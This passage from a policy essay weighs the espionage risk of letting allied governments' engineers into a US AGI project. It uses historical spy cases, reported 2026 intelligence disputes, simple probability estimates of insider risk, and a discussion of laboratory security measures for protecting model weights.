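One lesson is that allies steal what Washington refuses to share, so a partner in an AGI project would have less reason to spy on it. Pollard claimed he was making up for American secrecy, and by Ruder's account the slow pace of American sharing frustrated Captain Baek before Robert Kim began supplying him. Britain seems to fit too, since Washington has shared nuclear weapon designs with it since 1958 and no American is publicly known to have spied for it. But the two governments already trusted each other more than most allies do, so Britain's good behaviour may have led to the sharing as much as it resulted from it.

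The events of 2026, however, suggest that an ally may spy even while cooperating closely. Cooper (2026), the American commander in the Middle East, told senators in *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* that his forces had fought Iran for 38 days in coordination with Israel's. Ynet's *'War in English'* describes cells in both countries where Israelis and Americans compared intelligence and decided who would strike each target. An Israeli analyst quoted in JNS's *Never before in history have US, Israel integrated ops at this scale* called the "full intelligence sharing" totally unprecedented. That is one man's opinion, and neither government publishes a measure of what it shares. Still, few allies can have worked together more closely. In June, anonymous American officials said that Israel had been spying on Trump's advisers despite this cooperation, which Israel and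 the White House both deny.

If the officials are right, generous sharing does not stop an ally from spying. *Pentagon raises Israel spy threat to highest level* (Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies as saying of the Israelis that "they are exceedingly interested in what we are up to". The allegations are compatible with a narrower claim, that a government stops stealing particular information once it receives it. Israel was getting tactical information, and the officials accused it of seeking Trump's strategy, which Washington was not sharing.

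Even the narrower claim has exceptions. Israel would have received Recon Optical's camera when the company finished it, but Israeli officers took the drawings, apparently so that Israel could make the next one itself. A partner that could use the AGI project's model might likewise want the training methods so that it could build its own. A partner with both might still want to know what the president intended to do with the system.

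Sharing a secret also prevents an ally from stealing it only by giving the ally what it would have stolen. This makes sense if Washington does not mind the ally having the secret. If Washington does mind, sharing does as much harm as the theft would have, and the harm is certain, whereas the theft might never have happened.

South Korea may provide a test of whether refusing to share intelligence drives allies to spy. Teo (2026), in *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*, reports that Washington told Seoul in early April 2026 that it would restrict the satellite intelligence it shares on North Korea. If the restriction has that effect, South Korean officers should now be trying harder to get such information. There is no public evidence that they are, but Steven Lalas spied for Greece for 16 years before he was caught, so any evidence may take a long time to appear.

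### Would keeping allied staff out keep spies out?

Ten of the dozen best-documented insiders who served friendly governments, or whom investigators suspected of it, were American citizens. One could therefore argue that excluding allied engineers would do little to prevent espionage. A foreign service shut out of the project could still recruit the Americans inside it, as LAKAM recruited Pollard and Kadish.

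The problem with this argument is that Americans held nearly all the jobs with access to secrets. Suppose a workplace has 990 Americans and 10 allied nationals, and that nine of the Americans and one of the allied nationals are spies. Americans are then 90 percent of the spies, but an allied national is eleven times as likely to be one. The American cases show that citizenship is a poor guarantee of loyalty, but they cannot show that allied staff are just as safe.

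Allied staff would also increase the risk of American colleagues being recruited as spies. Half of the dozen insiders met their foreign contacts through lawful work, and a joint project would create much more such work. An allied engineer who never stole a file could still tell his embassy which American colleague was short of money, angry with management or fond of the engineer's country. Freeh told Congress that some governments used friendship societies, exchange organisations and trading companies to find and assess possible recruits while hiding their own involvement. In a joint project's offices, they could do this without such cover.

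Checking foreign staff when they apply would not catch everyone either. Freeh described two people who admitted to the FBI in 1989 that a foreign intelligence service had recruited them just before they left to study in the United States. Both later took jobs with American companies, spied on their employers, and worked for the service for 20 years. He did not name the country, so the case may not involve an ally, but it shows that a person with an ordinary student and work history may have been recruited before arriving.

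Excluding foreigners would make an AGI project harder to staff, however. They already do much of the work at American AI companies. AI Frontiers cites figures in which nearly half of the top researchers came originally from China, so a project that excluded them and also turned away British, Canadian and Korean applicants would have few people to choose from. Those it turned away could also take their skills to other countries. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer in California whom it suspected of being a communist. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. An allied engineer dismissed from an AGI project would probably find a job in his own country's laboratories and have little reason left to keep the project's secrets.

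### How much would 300 allied engineers add?

Invented numbers help to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 2,000 Americans work on the project for five years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any year of becoming a spy. If *p* is the yearly risk, *N* the number of people and *T* the number of years, and if each person decides independently, the chance of at least one spy is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

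Here *N* × *T* is 10,000 years of work, and 1 − 0.9999^10,000 is about 63 percent. Such a project would be more likely than not to contain a spy before a single foreigner joined. Allied staff change the figures as follows:

| Who works on the project | Chance of at least one spy in five years | Average number of spies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 Americans | 63% | 1.0 |
| 2,000 Americans and 300 allied staff with the same yearly risk | 68% | 1.15 |
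| 2,000 Americans and 300 allied staff with ten times the yearly risk | 92% | 2.5 |
| 1,700 Americans and 300 allied staff with ten times the yearly risk | 90% | 2.35 |

Allied engineers add little risk if they are as trustworthy as the Americans, but a lot if they are ten times as likely to spy. If they are about seven times as likely, 300 of them would be expected to include as many spies as 2,000 Americans. No public data establish this ratio. It could be one or thirty, or below one if the project screened foreigners more strictly than Americans. Any confident claim that allied staff are or are not an acceptable risk depends on an assumed value for the ratio.

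The yearly risk is also a guess. Taylor and Snow thought that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason. If so, the chance of a spy among the 2,000 Americans would be at most 2 percent, and adding 300 allied staff at ten times the risk would raise the total to about 5 percent. Their estimate is probably too low for a project that many intelligence services would want to penetrate.

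The weakest assumption is that each engineer decides independently whether to spy. An American spy usually makes that decision alone, but a government could ask all its engineers to collect at once. The risk would then depend mostly on what a few governments decided, and much less on whether a country sent five engineers or fifty. If each of eight partner governments had an independent 5 percent chance of giving the order within five years, the chance that at least one would give it is 34 percent.

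By the same formula, giving fewer people access would reduce the risk. Suppose only 50 people could reach a complete copy of the weights. At the original yearly risk, an all-American group would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing a spy over five years. If ten of the 50 were allied staff, each with ten times that yearly risk, the chance would be about 7 percent. Cutting the group from 2,000 to 50 therefore protects the weights far more than removing the allied staff does. It does little to protect the training methods, because the other 1,950 people would still know parts of them.

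### Which AGI secrets would an ally want?

Friendly governments that spied on the United States mostly wanted facts about third countries, technology that would help their companies, or knowledge of American intentions. These motives apply much more strongly to some of the three kinds of AGI secret than to others.

| What allies have usually wanted | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Plans and intentions |
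|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about third countries (Pollard, Kim) | Useful only as a tool for analysing other intelligence | Little use | American assessments of China's progress in AI |
| Company technology (France, Hitachi) | A finished product, ready to run | What a national company needs to build its own models | Release dates, prices, choice of suppliers |
| American intentions (Israel's alleged interest in the Iran talks) | Evidence of how capable the system is | Little use | The main target |

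The commercial motive threatens the weights and the methods. It would be strongest in countries whose companies already train large models, such as France, Japan and South Korea, because their engineers could use a stolen method at once. A partner without an AI industry would struggle to do much with one.

The other two motives would lead a spy to the project's leadership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run project have a geopolitics division to track adversaries' progress in AI and prepare for crises. It would write response plans for events such as a rival developing AGI, a threat of military action or the theft of the weights. Such a division makes sense, but it would hold the best American information about both China's AI and the government's intentions in an emergency. A service with Israel's or South Korea's past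 interests might want the division's files more than the weights, and could learn more from one indiscreet official there than from many engineers.

Although this suggests that most allies would leave the most dangerous material alone, the record is a poor guide for AGI because few allies have ever had so much to gain from a single theft. The closest comparison is the uranium missing from Apollo. If Israel took it, it did so because it believed its survival depended on a bomb and it had no legal supply of fuel for one. A government that came to see AGI in the same way might take similar risks, even if it had never recruited an American before.

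### Penalties agreed in advance

Friendly governments have faced few consequences for spying on the United States. Pollard spent thirty years in prison, but Israel became a major non-NATO ally in the year he was sentenced. When he moved to Israel, Netanyahu met him at the airport, which the German intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told DW was "quite an insult to the Americans". Jang (2026) writes in *U.S. raises Israel espionage threat level* that the United States and Israel have long known that they spy on each other and have generally tolerated it. Intelligence cooperation continued even after the reported "critical" rating, according to i24NEWS's *Pentagon flags Israel as top counterintelligence risk amid spying concerns*.

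A government that weighs only gains and penalties will spy if its expected gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If investigators expose one operation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times as large as the gain to deter spying. Allies could agree on a penalty that large for stealing a trade position, but it is hard to imagine one for stealing an AGI system. The heaviest penalty the project could impose would be expulsion, which might matter little to a government that had already copied the weights.

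Washington can punish an allied state when it wants to. In March 2026 Chung Dong-young, South Korea's unification minister, spoke publicly about a suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site that neither government had officially acknowledged. Teo reports that Washington regarded this as a leak of shared intelligence and restricted the satellite material in response. In June Washington asked South Korea to keep its main spy agency, the National Intelligence Service, out of a meeting with Japan about North Korean cyberattacks. The Dong-Ilbo's *U.S. distrust tests South Korea intelligence ties* (2026) reports that American officials feared the agency could leak secrets. On 8 October the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed partial restrictions and said they had not affected the country's security.

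The offence was a minister's public remark, so the case is weak evidence of how Washington would punish spying. It is more useful as an example of a penalty without agreed terms. On 9 October a senior American official said Washington expected Seoul to "uphold" the alliance's standards, particularly on intelligence and counterintelligence, according to The Korea Times' *US expects S. Korea to 'uphold' alliance standards amid intelligence cooperation concerns* (2026). That gave Seoul little guidance. Two weeks later, South Korean officials still disagreed about how serious the problem was, what had caused it and how close the allies were to solving it, according to Oh's *South Korean officials can’t agree on why US curbed intel sharing* (2026). A government that isn't sure why it is being penalised will find it hard to avoid repeating the offence.

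An AGI treaty could settle such questions beforehand by defining spying on the project, specifying who examines the evidence, and setting what the offending government would lose and for how long. For example, if a theft were proven, the member could automatically lose its votes and its access to new models for a year, and its staff could be sent home. Because the penalty would be automatic, the president would not have to decide during some other crisis whether to humiliate an ally.

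The offence would often be hard to prove, because intelligence agencies cannot always show their evidence. Prosecutors could not use the Venona messages against Fuchs, and the intercepts that supposedly revealed Israel's spying on the 2015 Iran talks are still secret. The accused government would deny everything, and the other members would have to take Washington's word. Some members could also retaliate if suspended. The Netherlands or Japan, for example, could slow deliveries of the chip-making equipment the project needed.

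The United States also spies on its allies, and those allies would expect the treaty to bind it too. In 2023, leaked Pentagon documents suggested that American agencies had listened in on internal South Korean government talks. According to DW, both governments denied it and jointly said that the documents were largely forged. A penalty does little when both the offender and the victim would rather keep the incident quiet.

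Secret evidence would be less of a problem if the theft took place on the project's own computers, because the project could show every member the same access logs without revealing an intercept or an agent. So a treaty penalty for copying the weights could be credible, though a penalty for eavesdropping on American officials probably would not be. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Such a strategy would deter allies better if it explicitly covered them.

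### What might happen to a stolen copy

An ally that steals a secret may trade it or fail to keep it from other countries. The country the GAO called Country A wanted American information partly to trade for political support and arms, and Country E could not stop the diversion of technology to other countries. American officials worried that a Soviet agent in Israel would pass on the documents Pollard had given the Israelis.

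No released official document shows that Pollard's material reached Moscow. An ally also has less reason to trade away AGI weights than a report on Syrian missiles. The missile report keeps most of its value to Israel after another friendly country reads it, but weights give an advantage mainly while few others have them. A government that sold them would be equipping its own competitors.

The greater danger is that someone else would steal the secrets from the ally. A government with a stolen copy would have to hide it from Washington, so it could not ask the project for help protecting it. Its intelligence service might guard a file better than a technology company does, but it would need engineers to run the model, and any of them could be a spy. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a spy each year, a secret site with 500 staff would have a 22 percent chance of having at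 least one spy within five years.

The same arithmetic applies to copies the project hands over legally. Belfield would allow licensed agencies in member countries to hold weights, and Forethought's plan would put half the computing power abroad. A lawful site could at least follow the project's security rules and accept its inspectors, and Washington would know where it was. This is a good argument for sharing openly, but only with an ally that would otherwise steal a copy.

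### Why one theft could matter more

Most earlier secrets took a great deal of work to use. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and separate plutonium, and they did not test a bomb for another four years. Someone who copies an AI model's weights can run the model almost at once, given enough suitable chips. An ally with large data centres would therefore gain much more from the theft than one without them, but a joint project would particularly want such an ally as a partner.

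Training methods take longer to use, and some of what a good researcher knows, such as which experiments are worth running and which results to distrust, is hard to write down. A spy who photographs documents cannot capture that knowledge, but an engineer who goes home after two years takes it along without breaking any rule. The French scientists who left Montreal were valuable to France because they had this kind of knowledge. An agreement about what departing staff may work on would protect the methods better than searches at the gate, but enforcing it would depend on the ally's courts.

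Pollard delivered documents every other Friday because intelligence goes out of date, and these repeated deliveries gave his colleagues a chance to notice him. The FBI caught him after about 17 months. Someone stealing model weights might need only one night, and punishing the thief 17 months later would not get the secret back.

Weights go out of date too if the project keeps replacing its models. A government that wanted each new version would have to send its thief back and risk exposure every time. But it could use a stolen AGI for AI research, and might then not need the next version.

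The project would therefore have to respond to a theft within hours. Hastings-Woodhouse lists stolen weights among the emergencies that need a plan in advance. She describes CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests copying it for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, and a similar system would suit reports of theft equally well. Members of an allied project would also have to decide beforehand who should receive a report of theft, because one of them might be responsible.

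### What laboratory security can stop today

The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from level 1, which protects against amateur hackers, to level 5, which would withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met level 3, which RAND expects to stop most criminal gangs and insiders. His judgement may be out of date, since companies have had two years to improve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of about 50 specialists from laboratories, government and industry who are working out how to reach level 5. It makes a weaker claim than Belfield's, that current best practice falls short of level 5, and predicts that laboratories will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research. The group wants laboratories to be able to activate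 level 5 within three to six months of choosing to, which would be too late if a spy were already inside.

Good security can make it difficult to copy the weights in bulk. The files can run to terabytes, and AI Frontiers calls copying them trivial for someone with unthrottled access, but a limit on how fast data can leave the building would slow the copying. A two-terabyte model would take about half an hour to leave at one gigabyte per second. At ten megabytes per second it would take more than two days, which would give guards time to notice. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on the five levels, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

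The National Security Agency tightened its rules after Edward Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, said it monitored staff extensively for unusual behaviour, and two authorised people now have to approve decisions about sensitive data. Requiring two approvals would have made it much harder for Pollard to carry out suitcases of documents, and monitoring might have caught Kim's searches sooner. In a joint project, however, two engineers from the same country could approve each other's requests on their government's orders. The two people would have to come from different countries, preferably ones with little reason to conspire.

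Vetting would help less. A full government background check can take months or years, and according to AI Frontiers, investigators probably could not complete one for many of the people a project would want. Gekker and colleagues recommend better vetting for AI staff, but their specialists did not score it among the ten most important recommendations. Even a thorough check would probably not exclude a Dutch or Korean engineer whose only unusual loyalty was to a friendly country.

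Letting partners use the model while the weights stay in America, as Belfield suggests, would not fully protect it either. According to Nevo, there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody can use the connection to extract its secrets, including the weights. An allied government could also train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, without recruiting anyone. The project could limit the number of questions and look for suspicious patterns, but a ministry's heavy but honest use might look much the same.

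The laboratory's security would no longer protect the project's plans once they reached Washington. The New York Times' *Pentagon sees growing espionage threat from Israel amid Iran talks* quotes two senior military officials as saying that Americans working with Israelis were well aware of the risk of spying before the new rating. Senior members of the administration had reportedly continued to discuss national security on their personal phones. An ally that wanted to know how the president meant to use AGI could start by listening in on those phones.
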